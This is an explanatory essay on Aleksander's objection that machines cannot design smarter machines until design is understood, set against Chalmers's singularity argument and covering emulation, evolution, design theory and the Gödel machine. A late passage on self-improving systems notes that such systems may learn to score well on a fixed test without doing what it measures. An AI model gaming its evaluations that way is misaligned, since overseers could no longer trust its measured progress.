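# Igor Aleksander's "philosopher's stone" objection to the singularity

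## Chalmers's argument that machines will design ever smarter machines

The "philosopher's stone" objection is an argument against the technological singularity, the idea that machines will one day design more intelligent machines, which will design still more intelligent ones, until intelligence far exceeds the human level. Igor Aleksander, an engineer of neural systems, published it in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012, in response to an article in the same journal two years earlier in which the philosopher David Chalmers made the case for a singularity. Alchemists hoped the philosopher's stone would turn base metal into gold. Aleksander sees a machine that can design better machines as AI's version of the stone, because nobody yet understands what designing involves.

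The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in 1983, and people have since used it loosely. Some mean any technological change so rapid that nobody can foresee the consequences, while others mean a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) chose a sense between these two, an intelligence explosion in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

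Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of their designers' work, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total. The designers get faster without getting better at design. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, and his main argument concerns intelligence.

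### Good's argument of 1965

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Chalmers starts from a passage in which Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

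Chalmers argues that a machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design something more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. If humans designed this machine, it is no more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. It can therefore design something more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same.

Part of this argument follows from Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Such a machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so anyone who grants that it exists must grant that it surpasses them at design. Whether anyone can build one remains open. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that to design the first one, we need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. He offered a theory of how the brain's cells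 work in groups as a contribution to that understanding, and expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, but declined to guess on what principles.

### The premises, the time scales and the defeaters

Chalmers works with three levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI, which he calls simply "AI", is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

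1. Absent defeaters, people will build human-level AI before long.
2. Once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers calls the premises equivalence, extension and amplification, in that order. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" means those periods added together. He chose these periods to be cautious. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Writing in 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He thought the main bottleneck was software, since nobody had come close to finding the right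 algorithms.

A "defeater" is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstantial, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational: people might lose interest in building AI+, governments might forbid it, or an AI+ might see that creating a successor was against its own interests. Chalmers does not count everything that could stop a singularity as a defeater, since that would make his conclusion close to trivial. The restriction matters for disputes about design because a war that stops a capable designer leaves the argument intact, while a designer that never had the capacity makes one of the premises false. Chalmers admits that the distinction is unclear in some cases, such as when resources run short.

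He also assumes that intelligence can be compared across systems, and for this argument he measures it only by behaviour. He can therefore set aside the objection, which he associates with John Searle and Ned Block, that a machine might behave like a person and still have no mind. A system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

### Equivalence: emulation and evolution

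Chalmers gives two arguments that human-level AI is coming. One relies on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, a system of law-governed parts, that we will be able to emulate it before long, and that if we emulate it, there will be human-level AI. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have denied that a computer could do what human minds do. Chalmers replies that his argument does not require the artificial system to be a conventional computer. If the brain uses some unusual physical process, engineers could use it too.

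The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This is the weaker of the two arguments. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in a commentary that intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely that happens, so we can infer little from its evolution here about how hard it is to evolve. They also defended the argument in part, citing cases in which intelligence evolved separately, as in octopuses. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers took the worry seriously enough to give evolution a secondary role and rely mainly on emulation to support the premise. His "seat-of-the-pants estimates" were roughly a century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another for the remaining structure of the brain, and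 a third for the body and its surroundings.

The two arguments suggest that human-level AI could be made by copying a brain or by artificial evolution, which breeds programs through variation and selection. Chalmers added two other methods: machine learning, in which a system improves through exposure to a suitable environment, and direct programming, which he thought unlikely to succeed.

### Extension: a method that people can improve

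Chalmers gets from human-level AI to AI+ with the idea of an extendible method, "a method that can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". If an extendible method produces human-level AI, we will soon be able to extend the method, and doing so will yield AI+. Both steps follow from the definition, so the claim that needs defending is that human-level AI will come from an extendible method.

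Some methods of producing human-level intelligence are not extendible. Biological reproduction produces it, but nobody knows how to improve the process to get geniuses. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Emulation therefore gives no direct support to the extension premise, although it is the method that best supports the equivalence premise. Chalmers answers that emulation would help people find an extendible method, since they could run emulated brains on faster hardware, modify them, or learn from them how thinking works. He considers programs, learning algorithms and evolutionary algorithms extendible in themselves, because people nearly always find ways to improve them.

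This premise is the first to rely on a capacity to design, and the designers are humans who must see how to improve the method and then improve it. Although the definition uses the word "easily", this takes a good deal of work. Chalmers's evidence that people can do it is the general record of computing, in which better products soon make existing ones obsolete. That record is decent evidence about software in general, but weaker evidence about a kind of software that nobody had yet written in 2010. According to Awret's (2012) *Introduction* to the commentaries on Chalmers's article, the AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked the premise on this point, arguing that breakthroughs in hardware design come unpredictably and in jumps, so nobody can count on the next one. McDermott also held that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that a small extension is enough, since the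 premise only has to reach AI+.

Chalmers considers two other ways to resist the premise. Humans might already be at or near the peak of possible intelligence, or they might be able to create intelligence up to exactly their own level but no higher. He finds neither very plausible, and the second would be an odd coincidence.

### Amplification: the proportionality thesis

From AI+ onwards, machines design the next systems. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, AI₀. Let δ be the amount by which AI₁ exceeds AI₀ in intelligence, and call one system "significantly" more intelligent than another when it exceeds the other by at least δ. For each later generation, AIₙ₊₁ is a system that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ.

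Chalmers argues by mathematical induction that each generation of AI will create a more intelligent one. By definition, AIₙ is more intelligent than its creator, AIₙ₋₁, and absent defeaters it will use whatever capacity it has to create intelligent systems. Chalmers adds the substantive claim that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AIₙ₋₁ can create. Since AIₙ₋₁ created AIₙ, the new system must exceed AIₙ by at least δ. The same reasoning then applies to the new system, so the series never stops, and enough steps of size δ add up to AI++. Chalmers also says the steps should come quickly, because AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

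The substantive claim rests on what Chalmers's 2010 article calls the proportionality thesis, the thesis that "increases in intelligence (or increases of a certain sort) always lead to proportionate ...". Chalmers calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument. Good's definition had linked intelligence to skill in design, but Chalmers defines AI+ by its intelligence alone, so he needs a separate principle to get from one to the other.

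Chalmers's argument for an explosion depends on the gains in intelligence being "proportionate". He suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say a hundred times. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation reaches the hundredfold mark. But returns might diminish, as in Chalmers's own illustration, so that a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each machine would still be smarter than the last, but intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above where it began, so there would be no explosion.

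Diminishing returns are one of three ways Chalmers thinks the thesis might fail. Intelligence might also have an upper limit, or it might correlate poorly with design capacity, so that "systems that are more intelligent need not be better designers". He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity. In response, he suggests that the gap in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The example shows that a modest advantage in ability can have a very large effect on what gets built. But the thesis concerns designers who make better designers. Turing's computer was not a better designer than Turing, and Chalmers had no example of a person who had built a better designer than themselves.

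Two years later Chalmers passed on a parody that makes the same point. A teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley had suggested that the argument about designing machines might also apply to teaching people. A superteacher would be someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could produce still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that we could train a superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and he notes that the capacity of the brain may set a limit. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form cannot be what makes Good's conclusion likely. A defender of the singularity can reply that AI design differs from teaching in these respects, and perhaps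 it does, but the conclusion then depends on whether design in particular is a skill that builds on itself.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system that people can create and that can keep creating systems of its own type, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He also does not need to assume a single quantity called intelligence, because any self-amplifying capacity will do, meaning one whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems that have it. His example is programming ability. People may be able to write programs that program better than they do, and those programs may write better ones. In principle the process could even begin well below the human level, with a system that was unimpressive overall but good at improving itself, though he thought it unclear in 2010 whether such a system was possible.

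Even with these concessions, the argument needs a capable designer at each step. In a footnote, Chalmers allows that biological evolution might be an example of less intelligent systems giving rise to more intelligent ones, but he sets it aside because by "creation" he means something more direct. The argument therefore relies on a capacity to design at the human step and again at every generation after the first AI+. There is at least a record of what human engineers have done, but in 2010 there was none for the later steps, where the argument relied on the proportionality thesis instead.

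### The symposium of 2012

Chalmers gave a plenary talk on the singularity at the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. At a party afterward, he and Uziel Awret agreed that the subject would suit a special edition of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Awret became guest editor and received enough commentaries to fill two issues, which came out in 2012.

By Chalmers's count, the contributors of the 26 articles included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, an economist, a physicist and a psychiatrist. By his rough tally, four articles endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, and about eleven others leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical, and about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical: those by Aleksander, Selmer Bringsjord, Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen, McDermott, Chris Nunn and Arkady Plotnitsky.

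Chalmers set out his argument in numbered premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He judged that, of the seven, only Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky addressed the premises in detail. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 contributions focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might largely determine whether the argument succeeded. Aleksander's doubt was about design, whereas Greenfield, Heylighen and Nunn feared that AI would leave out something essential to human intelligence: understanding (Greenfield), a body (Heylighen) or a culture (Nunn).

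## Aleksander's case that design must be understood before machines can do it

Igor Aleksander is an emeritus professor of neural systems engineering at Imperial College London. Around 1980, he, Bruce Wilkie and John Stonham developed WISARD at Brunel University, a pattern-recognition machine that learned from examples and that a company began selling in 1984. WISARD divided an image into small groups of pixels, stored the patterns that each group showed during training, and then counted how many groups of a new image matched a stored pattern. Aleksander told Moore, in *Igor Aleksander*, that he had always opposed discussing consciousness in technological terms, and that when someone suggested one of his systems might be conscious, he called the idea "absolute rubbish". He later changed his mind. In *Impossible Minds* (1996, later edition 2014), he treats the brain's neurons as the source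 of consciousness and tries to explain how they produce it. He doubts the singularity even though he thinks engineers can build a good deal of the mind.

"Design and the Singularity: The Philosopher's Stone of AI?" is Aleksander's short commentary on Chalmers. It is on pages 1 to 7 of the second special issue in the list on Imperial College London's *Emeritus Professor Igor Aleksander*. This account relies on three brief summaries: Awret's in the introduction to the symposium, Chalmers's in his reply, and a publisher's release for the later edition of *Impossible Minds*, where Aleksander returned to the subject.

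### Three accounts of the objection

Awret takes the objection to target the amplification premise, the step from AI+ to AI++, which assumes that design capacity grows in proportion to intelligence. According to Awret, Aleksander holds that building an AI that can design machines is much harder than Chalmers imagines, and that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity. Aleksander concludes that people will not, in the foreseeable future, design machines that design machines as well as people do.

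Chalmers reads Aleksander as arguing that existing AI gives us reason to think the singularity is far off, and that designing a system of greater than human intelligence "requires complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology". Chalmers does not mention diminishing returns, and he regretted that none of the commentaries focused on the proportionality thesis, so Aleksander probably said little about returns. Awret may have put the point in Chalmers's terms, since he arranged his whole introduction around Chalmers's premises.

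According to the publisher's release, the source closest to the argument about understanding, Aleksander holds that people must fully analyse the act of design before they can transfer it to programs. He also holds that nobody has analysed design in general, either "in principle" or in practice.

These accounts differ in how much they claim. Awret's "foreseeable future" is a claim about timing, and Chalmers can accept most of it. He replied that the distance between current AI and human-level AI may count against predictions of years, and perhaps of decades, but does little to undermine his own prediction, which allows for centuries. Both could be right if "foreseeable" means the next fifty years. Aleksander needs a reason to expect the obstacle to last if he is to threaten Chalmers's conclusion, and his best candidate is the missing analysis of design.

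The phrase "in principle" is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody can ever analyse design, which would make the obstacle permanent, or that nobody has an analysis even on paper, let alone a working program. The second reading fits better with Awret's summary, because someone who thought the analysis impossible would have no reason to limit the claim to the foreseeable future. It also fits Aleksander's career as an engineer building machines that do things people once thought only minds could do.

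### What the philosopher's stone has to do with it

Aleksander compares the self-improving machine to the philosopher's stone. Alchemists could say exactly what the stone was supposed to do but not how it would do it, and they had no theory of matter from which to judge whether it was possible. Similarly, Good and Chalmers say that a self-improving machine would produce a successor better than itself, but they don't explain how it would do so.

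The history of chemistry fits a claim of "not yet" better than a claim of "never". Physicists have since turned other elements into gold, in minute quantities, by bombarding their nuclei. They did so after learning what makes one element different from another, which fits Aleksander's view that understanding must come first. But other crafts developed in the opposite order. Smiths made good steel for many centuries before chemists identified carbon's role in it. The comparison explains what Aleksander thinks is missing, but it gives no reason to believe that designing is like making gold rather than steel.

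### The objection in premises

Neither Awret nor Chalmers nor the publisher lays the objection out step by step. A strong version would run:

1. A singularity needs machines that can design machines more intelligent than themselves.
2. People would have to give the first such machine its ability to design.
3. People can do that only if they have a theory of design: an explicit, general account of how a designer gets from a need to a working artefact and then improves on it, precise enough to program.
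4. Nobody has such a theory or is close to one.
5. So people cannot start a singularity in the foreseeable future.

This version requires less than the complete cognitive psychology in Chalmers's summary, which makes it harder to dismiss. An engineer could work out how people design bridges without also explaining how they recognise faces. But understanding design may still require understanding much of human cognition, because designers draw on memory, analogy and general knowledge of the world, and human beings are the only general designers available for study. Good also thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain or of human thought, but he expected people to acquire it in time.

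The objection counts against different premises of Chalmers's argument, depending on what human-level AI includes. If human-level intelligence includes designing as well as people do, then people cannot build human-level AI without a theory of design, and the equivalence premise fails. If a machine could match people in other respects and still be a poor designer, the equivalence premise still stands, but the proportionality thesis is in doubt, because a machine could have human-level intelligence without human-level skill in design.

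Chalmers rejects premise 3 because he thinks brain emulation, artificial evolution or machine learning could produce a capable machine without a theory of how it thinks. Aleksander's own work also makes the premise look doubtful, since WISARD could recognise a face without being given a theory of faces. Anyone who defends the premise has to explain why design is different. One possible answer is that WISARD's trainers knew whose face was in each picture and could label every example correctly, whereas nobody knows the correct design for a machine more intelligent than any that exists. At best, people can recognise a good design once they have it.

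Aleksander's premises do not include diminishing returns. Anyone who argues that each machine will design a successor with a smaller improvement than the last has granted, at least for the sake of argument, that people can build a machine able to design. Premises 2 to 4 together imply that people cannot yet do so. The two objections can both be true, but they need different evidence. A programmable theory of design would answer Aleksander's objection but not the one from diminishing returns.

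### Do theories of design exist?

By 2012 scholars had been proposing theories of design for more than forty years. None of the three summaries links Aleksander to those theories, so testing premise 4 against them goes beyond what he is known to have argued.

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called for a science of design in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). For Simon, people design whenever they devise ways of changing an existing situation into one they prefer, and much of this activity is search. In one of his examples, the designer chooses quantities of different foods to meet daily nutritional requirements at the lowest cost, given the price and nutrients of each food. Once someone has written the problem down in this form, a computer can solve it. When there are too many possibilities to examine, Simon's designer stops at the first solution that is good enough. Another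 method is means-ends analysis, in which a program finds a difference between the present state and the goal, looks up an action that tends to reduce that difference, and applies it.

This is a real theory, and programs based on the same idea do design things. To lay out a computer chip, engineers give a program a list of components, the connections between them and a quantity to minimize, such as the total length of wire. The program then searches for an arrangement that reduces this quantity, and finds layouts no person would have the patience to find.

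But the search starts only after somebody has decided what the possibilities are and what counts as better. A program for the diet problem will never propose a new food. Simon knew this. He thought that how a designer represents a problem could determine whether it was solved, and he left it to a future theory of design to explain how people create representations. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) he argued that even a vague commission, such as designing a house, requires no different kind of thinking. An architect's memory supplies one manageable sub-problem after another (the floor plan, then the roof, then the heating), and ordinary search can deal with each. If that is right, design is not mysterious, but a great deal of work remains, because the architect's memory has to supply the right sub-problem at the right moment, and Simon did not say in general how to build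 such a memory.

Armand Hatchuel and Benoît Weil, French design scholars, addressed this gap with C-K theory, which they presented in English in *A New Approach of Innovative Design* (2003). The knowledge space, K, contains propositions that the designer can judge true or false. The concept space, C, contains descriptions of things whose existence the designer cannot yet prove or rule out. Design begins when the designer forms such a description and succeeds when the designer learns enough to say that the thing can exist.

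A designer who knows only ordinary chairs cannot say whether there could be a camping chair that fits in a pocket. The designer might add a familiar property, such as aluminium legs, which only narrows the concept, or one that no known chair has, such as having no legs, which changes what "chair" means. Hatchuel and Weil call the second move an expansive partition and regard it as the source of novelty in design. The designer then returns to K to ask what keeps a person comfortable when sitting on the ground. If the answer is support for the back, a strap around the back and knees will do, and the concept has become a product.

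C-K theory is general and has a formal treatment that draws on set theory. It describes the moves that search within a fixed set of possibilities leaves out, but it has no rule for choosing among them. A designer could add any of countless properties to "chair", and almost none would lead to a useful design. The theory names the step of removing the legs and explains why it matters, but someone still has to think of it.

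Premise 4 therefore holds only in a narrower form. Researchers had analysed design rigorously by 2012, but nobody had produced a theory that both covered the framing of problems and was precise enough to program. Simon's account is precise enough to program once a person has framed the problem, while Hatchuel and Weil's is general enough to include the framing but too imprecise to program. How much this gap matters for a singularity depends on how much new framing the design of better AI requires. Simon's kind of theory might be enough for much of the work if most progress comes from searching among variations on known methods and judging them by a test score. The lack of a programmable account of framing matters more if progress depends on ideas that change what researchers are looking for.

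### How quickly returns would have to diminish

Invented numbers make it easier to examine the other objection in Awret's summary, that returns may diminish. Suppose the first designer has an intelligence of 1 and builds a machine with an intelligence of 1.1. If every later generation also gains 10 per cent, the tenth machine has an intelligence of about 2.6. In Chalmers's illustration of diminishing returns, where each percentage gain is half the one before, no machine ever passes about 1.21.

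These are two points on a scale. Let each machine's intelligence be 1.1 times its designer's intelligence raised to the power *a*, so that

Iₙ₊₁ = 1.1 × Iₙᵃ, with I₀ = 1.

When *a* is 1, design capacity grows in proportion to intelligence. When *a* is 0.5, a designer four times as intelligent builds a machine only twice as intelligent, and the gains roughly halve each time. For any *a* below 1, intelligence approaches a ceiling of 1.1 raised to the power 1/(1 − *a*).

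| Value of *a* | Intelligence after ten generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | none |
| 0.98 | 2.4 | about 117 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | about 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | about 1.2 |

Returns diminish in each of the last three rows, but with *a* at 0.98 the machines still become more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer after about 168 generations, which is enough for anyone who treats superintelligence as a hundredfold increase. With *a* at 0.9 they never become even three times as intelligent. Diminishing returns therefore rule out a singularity only if they diminish fast enough, and ten generations of data would barely distinguish the first row from the second. According to Awret's summary, Aleksander says only that returns may diminish, not how fast.

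Drew McDermott made the point more formally in the same symposium. He argued that Chalmers's argument is unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the fixed minimum gain, δ, that the argument requires of every new machine, which prevents the series from leveling off.

The reply is correct, but it shows only that the argument is logically valid. In the halving example, with δ set at 10 per cent, the first machine qualifies and its successor, which gains only 5 per cent, does not. The series as Chalmers defines it stops there, so the premise that each machine in the series will create another fails. Chalmers accepts that a critic may question that premise, and says only that McDermott's formal point gives no reason to doubt it. The definition of δ does not support the premise either. Whether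 real designers would keep achieving the minimum gain is an empirical question, which neither man could settle in 2012 by reasoning about series.

### The argument of 2017

Five years later Aleksander gave a different reason for doubting alarming predictions about machines. *Partners of Humans* (Aleksander, 2017) reviews what robotics laboratories had achieved and divides tasks into two categories. Machines work on "algorithmic" tasks, while conscious human beings also have "life-need" tasks, which are not available even to machines with cognition and an artificial form of consciousness. Aleksander argued that people who predict serious threats to humanity risk a category error, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's best-known example, a visitor who has seen the colleges and libraries of Oxford asks where the university is, as if it were one more building. As for jobs,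 Aleksander expected people and robots to work well together if education and retraining began early.

Aleksander's 2017 argument is new and does not depend on his design objection. It relies on a difference in kind between machines and people, which would remain even if research filled the gap in knowledge behind the design objection and produced a complete theory of design. The 2017 argument is closer to his work on consciousness. On his Imperial College London page, he complains that most claims to machine consciousness come down to algorithms, which he considers different in kind from the "dynamic and emergent" events in a brain.

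Machines' lack of needs would not by itself prevent them from designing, because people can supply the need, as clients do for architects. An engineer can likewise design a good wheelchair without needing one. This undercuts one way of joining the two arguments, which is to say that design starts from a need and so only humans can do it. If designing AI turns out to be an algorithmic task, the 2017 distinction is no obstacle to an intelligence explosion, since Chalmers measures intelligence by what a system does and his argument never requires the machines to have needs.

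## The reply that intelligence can be built without a theory of it

Chalmers gave Aleksander one paragraph of his 2012 reply, counting him among four sceptics who had voiced their doubts "without really engaging these arguments". He then answered the two points he found in Aleksander's commentary. He responded to the point about the distance between existing AI and human-level AI by repeating that he had predicted centuries, not decades. He answered the claim that designers need complete self-knowledge by saying that brain emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning could each produce intelligence without it.

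The complaint about engagement is partly fair. Chalmers had named all three methods in 2010, so anyone who holds that people must understand intelligence before they can build it should explain why all three would fail. None of the three summaries of Aleksander's view contains such an explanation. But Chalmers was answering the claim that building intelligence requires complete self-knowledge, and the weaker claim that it requires a theory of design is a better test of his methods.

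### Brain emulation

According to Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the builders of a brain emulation need a database of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. The builders do not need to know why a piece of cortex has the structure it has, or how the whole produces intelligence. Similarly, programmers who write emulators for old games consoles have to know what the processor does with each instruction, but they don't need to know how any of the games work.

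Sandberg and Bostrom add that builders still need some understanding of function, to tell which data matter and to check that the result behaves correctly. They also say that emulation is feasible only if the brain has a level of detail below which a simplified description is enough. A computer has such a level, because an emulator can reproduce its logic without tracking the currents in its circuits. At a 2007 workshop, most of the experts they polled put the brain's level somewhere between the firing of single neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) wrote in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that researchers still do not know which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and cannot yet infer what a circuit does from its structure.

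Work on the fruit fly shows how far builders can get without that knowledge. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system, and people were soon posting videos of simulated fly brains playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied, "We have not uploaded flies." *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that the map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay, nor the electrical properties of each neuron. Crude guesses can fill some of these gaps. Mineault describes a 2024 simulation in which Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron identical properties, tuned a single constant by trial and error, and still obtained simple behaviours. Their method included no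 description of the behaviours themselves, which is what Chalmers would hope to see.

Other simulations rely more on an idea of what the circuit is for. The journalist Xu Yue (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, described a model of the fly's visual system that researchers built from its wiring and a guess about its function, which made up for missing measurements. When they set the model to detect moving objects, the activity it predicted for each neuron agreed with recordings from real flies.

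Lifelike behaviour does not prove that anyone has copied a brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the hybrid walked like a fly. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so a good enough imitation would meet his standard as well as a copy would, but in this case machine learning produced the walking, not emulation.

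If emulation eventually works and somebody emulates a good engineer, the emulation would design as well as the engineer does, although nobody had written down a theory of design. That would refute the claim that people must analyse design before they can give it to a machine, but it would not give them a better designer. Chalmers conceded in 2010 that emulation "will not on its own suffice for AI+", so emulation answers Aleksander only on the equivalence premise. On the step beyond human level, Chalmers remarked that theoretical understanding "could come later", once researchers can experiment on the emulation.

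The remark is plausible, because researchers could pause an emulated brain, copy it, change one connection and run both copies on the same problem, which nobody can do with a living brain. But Sandberg and Bostrom think it entirely possible to know all the brain's parts and interactions without seeing how they produce intelligence. If researchers need a theory before they can improve on the original, then Aleksander was right that understanding comes first and wrong only about the stage at which it is needed. Chalmers can avoid this conclusion by supposing that researchers change connections at random and keep whatever helps, but that method is artificial evolution with a brain as its starting point.

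### Artificial evolution and machine learning

To breed programs, people need a way to represent candidates, a way to vary them, a test that decides which survive, and a lot of computing power. They do not need to know how the surviving programs work. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a reconfigurable chip to evolve a circuit that could distinguish two tones, but he could not fully explain how it did so.

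Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to evolve human-level intelligence. Arkady Plotnitsky objected in the symposium that evolution may depend on more complexity than anyone could reproduce in the time Chalmers allows. Chalmers replied that the process need not re-enact the history of life, only resemble it in the relevant ways. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument that such a process would finish within centuries.

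Machine learning requires an initial system, a learning algorithm and a suitable environment. The builders have to recognise success, or arrange for the environment to reward it, but they do not have to spell out the skill the system acquires. Chalmers adds that evolution and learning may produce intelligence in a way quite unlike the human one, so even a complete theory of human psychology might be of little help to the builders.

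Unlike emulation, both methods also bear on the step to AI+, since Chalmers expects people to be able to improve the algorithm and extend the process. Extending the process can mean running it for longer or on more computers, which takes money and engineering but perhaps no new idea. Improving the algorithm means designing a better one. Aleksander's objection does not apply to this step if longer runs alone are enough to reach AI+, but if the gains from longer runs tail off, someone will need a new idea.

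### Who designs the learning process?

Aleksander's best response starts from that last possibility, though it is a reconstruction, since none of the summaries attributes it to him. He could say that evolution and learning still need a designer to choose the test, the learning algorithm and the environment. When the process stops producing smarter systems, somebody has to find a better one, and nobody has analysed how that is done. Recent work on automated research gives him some support. *Beyond Fixed Representations*, a 2026 paper on open-ended AI, concludes that such systems can make nontrivial discoveries when a designer supplies a reliable way of judging results, a clear objective and a structured search.

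The rejoinder is weak against the extension premise. People already design and improve learning algorithms without a theory of design, because they need only the ability to design. The rejoinder is stronger against the amplification premise, where machines take over the work of improvement. The machines would then need that ability too, and people would somehow have to have given it to them.

The answer, also a reconstruction, is that a machine could learn to design the way it learns anything else. Architecture students learn by drawing buildings and having them criticised by teachers who could not write down their own judgement as rules. Similarly, a system might propose a change to a learning algorithm, train a small model with it, check whether the model does better, and improve at proposing changes over many thousands of rounds. Its builders would have specified how to score a design,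 but not how to arrive at one. If this works, the premise that a machine can be given the ability to design only through a theory is false.

This approach works only if the feedback is good. Each trial takes substantial resources, because the score comes from building and testing another AI system, and results from a small model may not hold for a large one. The test also has to keep distinguishing better systems from worse ones as they improve. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that several earlier self-improving systems kept their test fixed. Such a test stops separating good systems from better ones once scores approach the maximum, and a system may also learn to score well without doing what the test was meant to measure. The paper's method lets the evaluators change along with the systems they judge, but it accepts a new evaluator only after checking it against a standard that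 people must supply and that does not depend on the evaluators.

So Aleksander can still make a weaker version of his objection. People may not need to know how to design a better machine, but they, or something they trust, must be able to recognise one, even when it is more capable than they are.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, came to the symposium from the opposite side. As Chalmers reports his commentary, he wanted people to stop discussing the singularity so abstractly, because AI research was nearly there. His evidence was the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that he had specified formally nine years earlier. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how statements in a formal system can refer to themselves. It works as follows:

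1. Its programmers define a utility function, *u*. In the usual case this is the total reward the machine can expect from the present moment, *t*, until the end of its life, *T*.
2. They give it axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial program, the cost of each operation, whatever they know about its environment, and *u* itself.
3. The initial program has one part that works on the task and another that searches for proofs.
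4. The proof searcher produces pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite of the program and an attempted proof that the rewrite is worth making.
5. When it finds a valid proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

In symbols, with *r*(τ) for the reward at time τ and E for the expected value, the machine looks for a proof that

*u*(switch now) > *u*(keep the present program), where *u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)].

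If the machine keeps its present program, that program goes on searching for rewrites. A proof that switching is better therefore also shows that switching beats waiting for a later rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal" in this sense, provided that its axioms are consistent. Some proofs might be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes a moment to install, the machine can prove that the rewrite will save more time over the machine's life than installing it takes, without calculating the exact utility of switching or of keeping the present program.

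The Gödel machine is a problem for the claim that nobody has analysed design even "in principle". It is general, because a candidate can be any program that the machine can write, and it is precise enough to program. But it starts from a goal that people have already put into symbols, and it doesn't explain how a designer comes up with a good idea. Its proof searcher works through short programs that generate proofs, and each added instruction reduces a program's share of the available time.

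Suppose, for illustration, that the programs use ten possible instructions, and that the program that yields the needed proof is 20 instructions long and runs for 1,000 steps. The search gives that program one part in 10²⁰ of its time, so it takes roughly 10²³ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber proves that the search is optimal in its order of growth, but that result ignores constant factors, and here the constant is 10²⁰. He expects the machine to speed up its own proof searcher, but it has to find the first such improvement with the original, slow one. Programmers could shorten the wait by giving it a better searcher at the start, but then they would be doing the design work themselves.

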